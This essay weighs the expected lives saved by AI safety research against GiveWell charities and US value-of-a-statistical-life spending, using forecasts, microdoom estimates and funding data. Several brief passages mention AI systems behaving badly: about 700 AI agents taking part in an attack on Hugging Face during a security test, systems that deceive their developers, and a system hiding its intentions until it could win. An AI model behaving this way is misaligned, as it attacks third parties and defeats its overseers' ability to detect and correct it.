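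Superforecasters' track record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and on AI it has been poor. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page with a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. This is evidence against superforecasters' views on how soon advanced AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would kill anyone, a question on which neither group has a track record.

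The two groups still disagree, though less than they did. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice as high in 2026. The gap narrowed mostly because the experts' median fell, but this may not mean that any of them changed their minds, since the institute recruited the 2022 and 2026 experts separately. The superforecasters' median changed sharply only for the near future, rising from 0.01% to 0.1% for 2030.

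### The case for very low figures

Sceptics have reasons for doubt beyond the weakness of the surveys. Killing 800 million people within five years is extraordinarily difficult, and some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action long before that. One participant thought deaths on such a scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI playing a supporting role at most. Extinction requires a longer chain of events, which tends to make it less likely. Someone who gives even odds to each of six necessary steps would estimate the risk at 1.6%.

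That last argument is weaker than it seems. The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If companies have built and released systems that deceive them, a further failure is more likely than it looks today, and 50% may be too low. A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways the same disaster could happen.

The hope that warnings will come in time was partly tested in 2026. In July, during a security test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower development. Irving thought this inadequate, because the companies could stop on their own. The attack did prompt a response, but it killed nobody, and a system that hid its intentions until it could win might give no warning.

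Even at the sceptics' 0.12%, the table shows about 4 million expected deaths. The sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has shown they can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 when the event has never happened. A risk of 1 in 100,000, spread evenly to 2100, would mean about 35,000 expected deaths. Jones uses 1% in his model of government spending, a figure between the sceptics' estimate and those of most of the experts. Choosing among these estimates requires a rule for acting when informed people disagree this much.

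## How much does additional safety work lower the risk?

A donor who has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe still needs to estimate how much a given amount of safety work would reduce it. This input has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, whereas people who forecast the risk can point to their record on other questions.

Some estimates assume a round number. Lewis, for example, assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. This makes the arithmetic easy but gives readers no way to check whether 1% is more accurate than 0.1% or 5%.

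Shulman and Thornley's thought experiment, in which they imagine many worlds like ours, is a little more informative. They set a low bar for their package of measures, which would cost less than $400 billion over ten years: preventing a catastrophe in 1 world in 1,000. They give 5 in 1,000 as a better estimate. They put the decade's risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85%, which means a catastrophe in 18 or 19 worlds in 1,000. The package would therefore have to prevent about 5% of catastrophes to save one of those worlds, and 27% to save five. The first figure does look like a low bar, but the second is ambitious for a package whose nuclear measures, as they concede, have effects that experts disagree about.

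AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the benefit comes from that spending. If it produced a tenth of the 0.1-point reduction in risk, and each catastrophe killed 5 billion people, it would save 500,000 expected lives at $20,000 each. If it produced half the reduction, the cost would be $4,000 per life.

### Judging a project directly

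Another method is to state the effect of one project or one career in microdooms. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, has built a cost-effectiveness model for comparing causes. Its staff expected a small project on AI misalignment to lower existential risk by between 1 and 55 microdooms, which is 8,000 to 440,000 expected lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone. They gave a programme costing more than $8 billion only a 3% chance of success. A critic on a forum thought both estimates far too pessimistic. The institute replied that it had doubts about how much money can achieve by itself, a disagreement that no past case can settle.

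Chances this small are hard to grasp intuitively, so *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* suggests a benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future. Someone whose career in AI safety has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. One in 10 billion is 0.0001 microdooms, or about 0.8 expected lives. Every estimate below exceeds this very low benchmark, but that doesn't show which of them is right.

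### Dividing the field's effect by its headcount

One way to estimate a researcher's effect is to guess what the whole field achieves and divide by the number of people in it. The forum post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* does this for a low case and a middle case. In the low case, 20 years of research have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.01 points, or 0.01 microdooms for each of 10,000 researchers. In the middle case, five years of research have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five points. The expected reduction is 2.5 points, or 10 microdooms for each of 2,500 researchers, which is a thousand times as much per researcher as in the low case.

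The post then multiplies by the years of life at stake, which are also higher in the middle case, and divides by the length of the research. Saving one life takes a researcher about a year of work in the low case and about five minutes in the middle case. The post doesn't specify whether its "decrease in the final risk" is in percentage points or a share of the risk, but its arithmetic treats it as percentage points. If it were a share of a 10% risk, every estimated benefit would be a tenth as large.

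One reader asked whether most of these researchers actually work on product safety, which might do little to prevent extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of about 2,000 people do useful work can adjust the estimate. But if the total effect stays the same, each of those 200 contributes ten times as much and the rest contribute nothing, so the expected effect of a newcomer who could end up in either group doesn't change.

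An average can therefore be a poor description of a typical person. Suppose that 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. If contributions follow a Pareto distribution, a standard skewed distribution, and the top tenth of people account for 90% of the reduction, the person in the middle of the ranking contributes only about 31 microdooms. Even someone who outperforms 90% of colleagues contributes about 269, still below the average. A student who can't predict their rank can reasonably use 286, but someone with good evidence of being in the middle should use 31.

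### What the next person adds

A larger problem with dividing by headcount is that the average probably overstates what one more person would add. If 1,000 people have some chance of averting a disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, because the first 500 will take on the most promising work.

A logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount, shows how large the error can be. Suppose that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points:

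reduction achieved by n people = 20 points × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

reduction added by the next person ≈ 20 points ÷ (n × ln(100,000))

Each doubling is worth about 1.2 points. The table gives the results for three sizes of field.

| People in the field | Total reduction | Average per person | Added by the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 microdooms | 50 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 microdooms | 16 microdooms |
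| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 66 microdooms | 9 microdooms |

On this curve, the average effect per person is ln(n) times the marginal effect, so the average overstates what someone deciding whether to join would add by a factor of six to eight. The curve also implies that the first 350 people achieved half of what 100,000 could, which nobody has shown.

Returns might not diminish. If expanding the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowered the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, each new person would lower it by about 10 microdooms, regardless of how many had joined before. Returns might even increase for a while, since a large organisation can run projects that its members couldn't manage separately. Diminishing returns are the more natural assumption for a field where people pursue the best ideas first, but how quickly they diminish is a guess.

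### One career worked through

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a forum post by an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania, applies diminishing returns to a single career. It assumes that AI has a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes 5% of that risk. The career is short because the post expects advanced AI by about 2033, after which safety research will either have succeeded or no longer matter. With those inputs, the marginal effect on living people is:

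1. The graduate works for 3.6 years, producing 0.3 times as much as an average researcher for two years and 0.7 times as much after that. This makes 1.7 researcher-years.
2. Adding 1.7 to the field's total of 15,000 researcher-years is 0.000165 of a doubling.
3. Multiplying by 5% and by 0.75% gives 0.062 microdooms.
4. The post assumes that 30% of this would not have happened anyway, which leaves 0.019 microdooms, or about 150 expected lives if everyone would die.

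The post's headline estimate is $13.6 million worth of good, counting some future people and valuing each life at $4,000. That implies about 0.038 microdooms, twice the result above. The estimate would be too high if it gave the graduate a proportional share of the field's total effect instead of only what the graduate adds.

The table gives 16 microdooms for a field of 1,100, about 850 times the 0.019 here. A factor of 32 comes from the value of a doubling, which is 1.2 points in the table's calculation and 0.0375 in this one. Another factor of 8 comes from measuring a short junior career against all the work the field will do by 2033, and the remaining factor of 3.3 comes from the 30%.

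None of these inputs is reliable. The post credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, until a member pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the number of lives the graduate can be expected to save from 150 to about 5,000. The author, who had used a language model to find sources, could not say where the lower figure came from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The author now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 5% has an even weaker basis. It came from a forum comment that merely supposed 5–10% per doubling, and it is the parameter the post's author is least confident about.

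### Would someone else have done it?

The 30% in the last step allows for replaceability. If a graduate turns down a job and an equally good candidate takes it, the field loses nothing. The same is true when a donor turns down a project and another funder pays for it.

The post cites MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. Applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research grows only 1.25-fold. This supports the post only if few of the applicants are good enough, because otherwise more applicants for each job should make any one of them easier to replace. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some still leave places empty, which suggests that the people running them see a shortage of suitable candidates.

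Safety work that somebody else would have done later can still help if it is done in time. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* models a researcher's impact as speeding up alignment research. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that dangerous AI arrives, and that it kills everyone unless researchers have solved alignment by then. Bringing the solution forward by a day would remove about 55 microdooms of risk. If 1,100 equally productive people work on the problem, a year of work by one of them might bring the solution forward by 1/1,100 of a year, or about eight hours, which would remove about 18 microdooms. The post calls its assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and leaves open whether more realistic ones would raise or lower the result.

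A donor also needs to know what the extra researcher costs. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes grants of up to $200,000, generally starting at $20,000, to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. If a year of research costs $200,000, the career above costs $720,000, or about $4,800 per expected life with a 0.75% risk and $145 with a 25% risk. If the same money added the 16 microdooms from the logarithmic curve, the cost would be about $6 per expected life. Knowing the price of a researcher barely narrows this range, because nearly all the disagreement is about what the researcher achieves.

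### A field that is growing quickly

About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance and advocacy. The number of technical staff had been growing by 21% a year, and the number of non-technical staff by about 30%.

These counts cover people at organisations known for AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that they miss many academics who do the same work under another name, and said that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Other counts may be too high. The analysis lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI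 safety research* reports that, according to several people, the total is now nearer 2,000. The leading companies employ only a small share of these people. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Funding is growing faster than headcount. The table uses Manifund's estimates, many of which are best guesses from public statements.

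| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
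| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give through others. They also leave out most of what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants. Even so, spending by these funders seems to have roughly tripled in a year.

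On a logarithmic curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending. Suppose that doubling the field's yearly budget for ten years would remove 5% of a 10% risk. If the field currently spends $566 million a year, an extra $1 million a year would remove about 12.7 microdooms for a total of $10 million, or about $98 per expected life. If it spends $1.85 billion, the same money would remove 3.9 microdooms, at about $320 per life. A donor who relies on a calculation from 2025 may therefore overestimate the effect of a donation by a factor of three, even if nothing else has changed.

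The same reasoning applies to future growth. If the whole field grew by 21% a year, it would have about 5,000 people by 2033, and the next person to join would avert about 3.4 microdooms on the earlier curve instead of 16. If dangerous AI arrived sooner, the field would be smaller and each additional person would have a larger effect.

Growth may not reduce the marginal effect this much. Researchers can now experiment on far more capable systems than in 2022, so a year of work may teach them more. Money and people may also be complements. Perhaps 30 to 60 people choose AI safety grants, while training fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If there is plenty of money and too few people to place it well, one more good grantmaker could be worth much more than the average calculation implies, and one more dollar could be worth much less.

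### Work that raises the risk

All these figures assume that safety work either helps or does nothing. A commenter on the career-value post argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Work on today's models might also draw people away from research that would matter more for future ones. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, has suggested that public worry about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI.

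By one estimate, 400 hours of work on a machine-learning project with no safety purpose would bring advanced AI forward slightly and so take about 17 years of life in total from existing people. In the low case of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the same amount of safety work would save about 8 life-years, so a safety project that sped up AI by the same amount would do more harm than good. In the middle case, the safety work would save about 200,000 life-years, and the harm would hardly matter.

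False reassurance is harder to quantify. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and their employers, and a government that hears of steady progress may see less need to restrain companies. Safety work could also delay the first serious failure until systems are powerful enough to make it much worse. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, raises this possibility. Preventing small accidents could similarly remove warnings that would have led people to take precautions.

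The calculation can include such harm. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* quoted default settings from the Rethink Priorities model, in which a small project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. Otherwise, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the help would have been. If success would remove 100 microdooms, the expected reduction is 3.6% × (70 − 9), or 2.2 microdooms, compared with 2.5 if harm were impossible. If a harmful project did as much damage as a successful one did good, the expected reduction would fall to 1.4. If it did more than 2.3 times as much, the project would increase the risk on average.

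A modest chance of harm therefore changes the estimate much less than the disagreement over tractability does, unless the harm could exceed the benefit. Some projects are riskier than others, so a donor can avoid some of the danger by choosing among them. The commenter who thought past research had been harmful advised people not to enter the field until they could explain what had gone wrong and how they would avoid repeating it.

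### What funders can measure

Funders have begun to evaluate this work more systematically. Rethink Priorities now runs a fund that spreads donations across causes, and it rates other funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support. For AI projects, these ratings still depend on an assumption about how much each project lowers the risk.

Direct measurements cover earlier steps. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, reports 30 launches and 200 career transitions. Some of these people would have entered the field without help. A funder could learn how many by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would replace the guessed 30% with evidence. Tests could also show whether a new method makes AI systems deceive people less often, at least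 in the situations the researchers thought to test.

If a programme lowered the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, the chance of avoiding one would rise from 90% to 90.1%. Survival would be almost equally likely whether or not the programme worked, so even after a century without a catastrophe, its funders would have almost no evidence of whether they had helped.

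## How do the estimates compare with the best global health charities?

Donors who care only about living people already have good ways to save them. GiveWell, an American organisation that searches for the most cost-effective charities, estimates what each of its top charities spends to prevent a death. These are the averages in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* for money it directed in 2022–2024:

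| Charity | What it provides | Cost of providing it | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements for children under five | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child per season | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Cash for caregivers who bring babies to be vaccinated | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

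Saving a life costs far more than treating a child because most of the children would have survived anyway.

### How GiveWell calculates the cost of a life

GiveWell (2024) explains its method with a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, where it estimated that $3,000 would save one life:

1. Delivering a monthly course of medicine costs $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. A child needs an average of 4.4 courses to get through the malaria season, so the money protects 498 children under five.
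3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year among these 498 and the older children around them, who also benefit because the disease spreads less.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
5. The medicine prevents 46% of them, or 1.3.
6. Other funders respond by moving some of their own money elsewhere, which brings the total down to 1.0.

This is the same kind of calculation as for AI safety, including the allowance for what others would have done.

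Some inputs to the cost per life saved are uncertain. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) relies on trials in which the medicine reduced malaria cases by 75%, and assumes deaths fall in proportion. One large study of real programmes found a reduction of only 25% to 55%, which would make saving a life 1.4 to 3 times as expensive. Records of causes of death are also unreliable in the countries concerned. GiveWell's best guess for Burkina Faso is that malaria kills 0.67% of unprotected young children a year, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 0.31% to 0.95%. At the low end of that range, saving a life would cost about twice as much.

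GiveWell may also count the same life more than once, if a frail child would die without protection this year and again next year. According to *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year*, GiveWell thinks this inflates its estimates by about 10%, and by 80% in the worst case. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, which funds both global health and AI safety, compared its cost-effectiveness estimates with GiveWell's for the same grants and found that its own were 1.11 times as high on average. Overall, GiveWell's figures could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two or three.

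### Two early comparisons

The Oxford Prioritisation Project calculated that £10,000 would have to save about three expected lives to match the Against Malaria Foundation. The project put the risk at 5% by 2100, so £1 billion would have to remove 0.08% of that risk, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ percentage points per £10,000. A reader of Lewis calculated that £10,000 would reduce the risk by about 10⁻⁹ percentage points in Lewis's model, and thought this fitted Lewis's finding that reducing extinction risk was nearly as good as fighting poverty. But that reduction is only one-fortieth of the project's threshold.

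The same reader had helped to build the Causal Networks Model at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the estimate of £2 per QALY. In the model, £5 billion of research saves 98 million expected lives, at £51 each. The reader later thought the cost should be 10 to 100 times higher, which would make it £510 to £5,100 per life. The top of this range is more than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life.

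### The estimate by Denkenberger and colleagues

A wider range comes from Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Their main aim was to compare AI safety with preparing foods that people could produce without sunlight after a nuclear war. They also estimated that AI safety saves lives in the present generation for $16 to $12,000 each, when GiveWell's range was $900 to $7,000. They gave most inputs as ranges, but the averages show how the model works:

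1. They estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in two ways, which give about 4% and 8%. Counting the first twice as heavily as the second gives 5.4%.
2. Doubling all the work on AI safety would prevent 3% of catastrophes. Divided among 500 researchers, this is 0.006% each.
3. The next researcher achieves 1.4 times this average, and attracts others to the field, so that it gains 2.3 people in all. Together they prevent 0.019% of catastrophes.
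4. Removing 0.019% of a 5.4% risk is about 10.5 microdooms, or 95,000 of the 9 billion people they assume would die.
5. A researcher's career costs $6 million, so each life costs about $63.

The published range does not match the paper's other results, which imply about $11 to $5,600 per life. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the range, citing unpublished work, so the range may come from an older version of the model.

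Three of the model's assumptions lower the estimated cost of saving a life through AI safety work. The model leaves out the pay of the extra people who join the field, and including it would multiply the cost by 2.3. It also counts 9 billion deaths no matter when in the century the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe is equally likely in any year, an average of only about 2.6 billion of today's people would still be alive when it happened, which multiplies the cost by 3.5. Finally, the model assumes there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives, but some counts already put the field at 2,000. With that many people, an additional researcher would achieve a quarter as much. Together, these changes raise the cost from $63 to about $2,000 per life, which is still cheaper than GiveWell's charities, but not by much.

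### Two estimates from April 2026

The estimate from the forum LessWrong that ranged from one life saved per year of work to one every five minutes counts life-years rather than lives. Its low case assumes that 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left to live. Extinction in 30 years would take the last ten years from each of them, or 83 billion life-years in total. A 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 8.3 million life-years, or 830 for each of 10,000 researchers.

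In the middle case, extinction would come in ten years, and longer lifespans and new births raise the total at stake to about 500 billion life-years. A 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points would save an expected 12.5 billion life-years, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers. Without the longer lifespans and new births, the figure per researcher would fall to about 2.7 million. The two cases differ by much more than that, mostly because of different guesses about what research achieves.

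The other estimate, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, calculates that a graduate would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as by working on AI safety. But this counts 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If only living people are counted, the career saves about 150 expected lives. GiveWell's charities could save that many for $600,000, or about $170,000 for each of the career's 3.6 years.

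The original calculation used 0.75% for Samotsvety's estimate, which was actually 25%, an error the author acknowledged in May 2026. With the correct figure, the career saves about 5,000 lives in expectation, and matching it would take $5.6 million a year. This correction alone raises the near-term result above the original headline figure, which included future generations.

### The estimates side by side

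The table converts pounds at $1.40, roughly the rate in 2018, when readers discussed the two early comparisons. For the two estimates from 2026, it assumes a year of research costs $200,000. Life-years come from each source where it gives a figure. Otherwise, the table assumes 32.5 years per person, or 58 for a small child saved from malaria. Some rows include people not yet born. The table omits Effective Altruism New Zealand's range of $1.06 to $1,200 per life because it was published without a calculation.

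| Estimate | Risk of catastrophe | Effect of the work | Cost per life | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | – | – | $3,500–5,500 | $60–95 |
| Oxford Prioritisation Project (break-even only) | 5% by 2100 | £1 billion must remove 0.08% of the risk | $4,600 | $140 |
| 2017 forum comment | 10% in 50 years | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | $125 | $4 |
| Lewis | 0.01% a year | $1 billion removes 1% of a year's risk | $130,000 | $4,050 |
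| Causal Networks Model | 7% by 2050 | £5 billion removes one point | $71 | $3 |
| The same, with its co-author's correction | Up to ten times lower | Researchers cost up to ten times more | $710–7,100 | $30–290 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, as published | About 5.4% in 100 years | Doubling the work removes 3% of the risk | $16–12,000 | $0.50–370 |
| LessWrong, low case | Not stated | 1% chance of removing one point | $48,000 | $4,800 |
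| LessWrong, middle case | Not stated | 50% chance of removing five points | $12 | $0.20 |
| "I Ran the Numbers", as published | 0.75% | Doubling the work removes 5% of the risk | $4,800 | $150 |
| The same, with the correct forecast | 25% | Doubling the work removes 5% of the risk | $145 | $4.50 |

The highest estimate of AI safety's cost per life saved is about 11,000 times the lowest, and GiveWell's figures fall between them. AI safety is clearly less cost-effective than the best global health charities on Lewis's assumptions and in the low LessWrong case, but clearly more cost-effective in four other rows. The remaining estimates are too close to GiveWell's figures, or their ranges are too wide, to show which is better.

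### Why the unit matters

GiveWell's top charities mostly save children under five, so counting life-years favours them. If a malaria charity and AI safety work both cost $4,500 per life saved, the charity costs about $78 per life-year and AI safety work costs $138. AI safety work would have to save lives for about $2,500 each to match the charity on life-years.

GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to preventing a child's death from malaria before age five and 73 to preventing a later death from malaria. With these weights, AI safety would have to save people over five for about $2,800 each to be as cost-effective. GiveWell also estimates that 15% to 35% of the medicine's benefit comes from higher earnings later in life, which a count of deaths leaves out.

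The gap widens if the catastrophe is far away, because people alive today will have fewer years left by then. In the low LessWrong case, each victim loses only ten years of life. AI safety work then costs about 11 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities, but 62 times as much per life-year.

Other assumptions narrow the gap. Some philosophers think a young adult's death is worse than a baby's, which would favour AI safety. If medical progress let everyone live to 200, a two-year-old would have 198 years left and the average person 162, so saving the child would add only about 22% more years of life.

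### The case for AI safety and the case against it

Supporters can argue that AI safety work only has to reduce the risk slightly to match the best charities. At $4,500 per life, $1 billion given to GiveWell's charities saves about 222,000 people. To save as many, $1 billion of safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 28 microdooms, or 0.0028 percentage points. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody alive today, that is 0.028% of the risk.

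"I Ran the Numbers" adds that advanced AI makes donations to global health less valuable. A child saved from malaria may die in an AI catastrophe soon afterwards, or AI may end poverty and cure malaria, so that the child would have survived without the donation. It estimates that this removes 26% of the value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. The first point is sound, but it matters little unless a catastrophe is both likely and close. The second point accounts for nearly all of the 26%, but it applies only to money that a charity has not yet spent when the cure arrives, so it doesn't reduce the value of saving a child who would otherwise die of malaria this year.

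Lewis thought we should be suspicious if work on extinction risk, which people originally chose for the sake of future generations, also turned out to be the best way to help people alive today. He concluded that it was a cost-effective way to help them, but probably not the most cost-effective. Most people who make these estimates also already take extinction risk seriously, so their guesses about what research can achieve may be too hopeful.

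GiveWell's top charities may not be the best global health options for donors either. In 2025, about $303 million, or 71% of the money GiveWell directed, went to other programmes, such as malnutrition treatment and water quality. GiveWell now recommends that donors give to its All Grants Fund, which can support any of these programmes. But it expects its grants to more than double to over $1 billion in 2026, and it generally expects saving a life to become more expensive.

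Even a donor who prefers preventing catastrophes to fighting malaria might not choose AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues report that preparing for a 10% fall in world food production would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. All four researchers are associated with research on these foods, which is a reason to check that estimate independently.

### The input that decides

The answer depends on how many living people AI is expected to kill and how much of that risk more money would remove. Suppose funders spend $1.85 billion a year for ten years, and each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk. An extra dollar would then save at least as many expected lives as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities, at $4,500 per life, if a doubling would save at least 2.85 million expected lives ($18.5 billion × ln 2 ÷ $4,500). Dividing 2.85 million by the number of deaths expected from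 AI gives the share of the risk that a doubling must remove.

| Whose estimate of the risk | Expected deaths among people alive today | Share a doubling must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 600 million | 0.5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if nobody survives | 190 million | 1.5% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026, if nobody survives | 88 million | 3.2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, allowing for survivors | 62 million | 4.6% |
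| Sceptical group, 2023 | 4 million | 71% |

At the sceptics' low estimate of the risk, AI safety work would fall short of the best charities unless doubling its budget removed at least 71% of that risk, which hardly anyone thinks it would. Counting life-years instead of lives raises every threshold by a factor of at least 1.8, which puts the sceptics' threshold above 100%.

For everyone else in the table, the answer depends on tractability. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that doubling the work would remove between 0.1% and 10% of the risk, with an average of 3%. The other four thresholds fall within that range, so people who agree about the risk can still reach opposite conclusions about where to give.

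### Trials against judgement

Researchers have tested the medicine in randomised trials, and Malaria Consortium surveys households to find out how many children received it and records the cost of delivery in its accounts. GiveWell still has to guess at some inputs, such as the chance that another funder would have paid, which it puts at 10% to 65% depending on the place. It also admits that it has rarely checked its predictions, but it could, and it plans to investigate whether other funders filled the gaps it left.

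Evidence of this kind also makes large mistakes easier to notice. The 0.75% in "I Ran the Numbers" was too low by a factor of 33, and nobody pointed out the error for almost six weeks. A 33-fold overestimate of malaria deaths in Burkina Faso would mean that 22% of unprotected young children die of the disease every year, which anyone familiar with the country would know was wrong. Readers can't rule out either 0.75% or 25% as a forecast of AI catastrophe in the same way.

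Weak evidence is a reason to adjust hopeful guesses downwards, although it does not show that saving a life through AI safety costs more than estimated, because the guesses could be wrong in either direction. GiveWell makes this kind of adjustment in its own calculations. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell prefers to use sceptical inputs rather than rank programmes by a pessimistic percentile of their possible results. For example, GiveWell cuts the estimated effect of malaria prevention on later income by 70% because it doubts the quality of the studies. The same cut to the assumed effect of safety research would raise the adjusted Denkenberger model's estimate from $2,000 to about $6,700 per life, more than any of GiveWell's top charities spends to save a life.

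## How much would a government spend if it counted only its living citizens?

A donor comparing charities wants to know where a dollar saves the most lives. A government considering a safety measure usually asks whether it is worth more to its citizens than it costs them, so officials have to put a dollar value on preventing a death. American agencies use more than $13 million, about 3,000 times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save a life. The same safety work can therefore look like a bargain to the US government and a poor choice to a donor, even if both agree about how much it lowers the risk.

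### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL isn't an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

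Economists can estimate what people would pay to lower their risk of death by asking them or by studying choices they already make. Shulman and Thornley mention purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra pay for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. If a job adds 1 in 10,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, the extra pay comes to $10 million per expected death. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

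The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. The Department of Health and Human Services had a central estimate of $13.6 million in 2024 dollars (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, 2025). The two main calculations of what the US should spend on catastrophic risk use lower figures. Shulman and Thornley start from $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and Jones uses $10 million.

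*horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, endorses the economist Peter Dorman's objections to the wage studies behind these figures. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways besides the danger, and the studies adjust for too few of them. Researchers also tend to try many regressions and stop when one gives a result with a plausible sign and size. The post still defends dollars per life as a useful baseline for deciding how to spend money.

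Political support for the method may be weakening too. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes a decades-long consensus on the VSL across administrations and warns of a move away from valuing avoided deaths. A calculation based on the VSL may not persuade a government that has stopped using it.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply the VSL to their package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and they count only the benefits to Americans:

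1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
2. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The money goes out at the start of the decade, but the benefit is assumed to arrive only at the end. Discounting at 7% a year divides the benefit by 1.07¹⁰, or 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.
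6. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion.

The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody born after 2025 counts. Most of the assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to it. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Updating only the VSL, to the current $14.2 million, raises the original $646 billion in benefits to $1.31 trillion.

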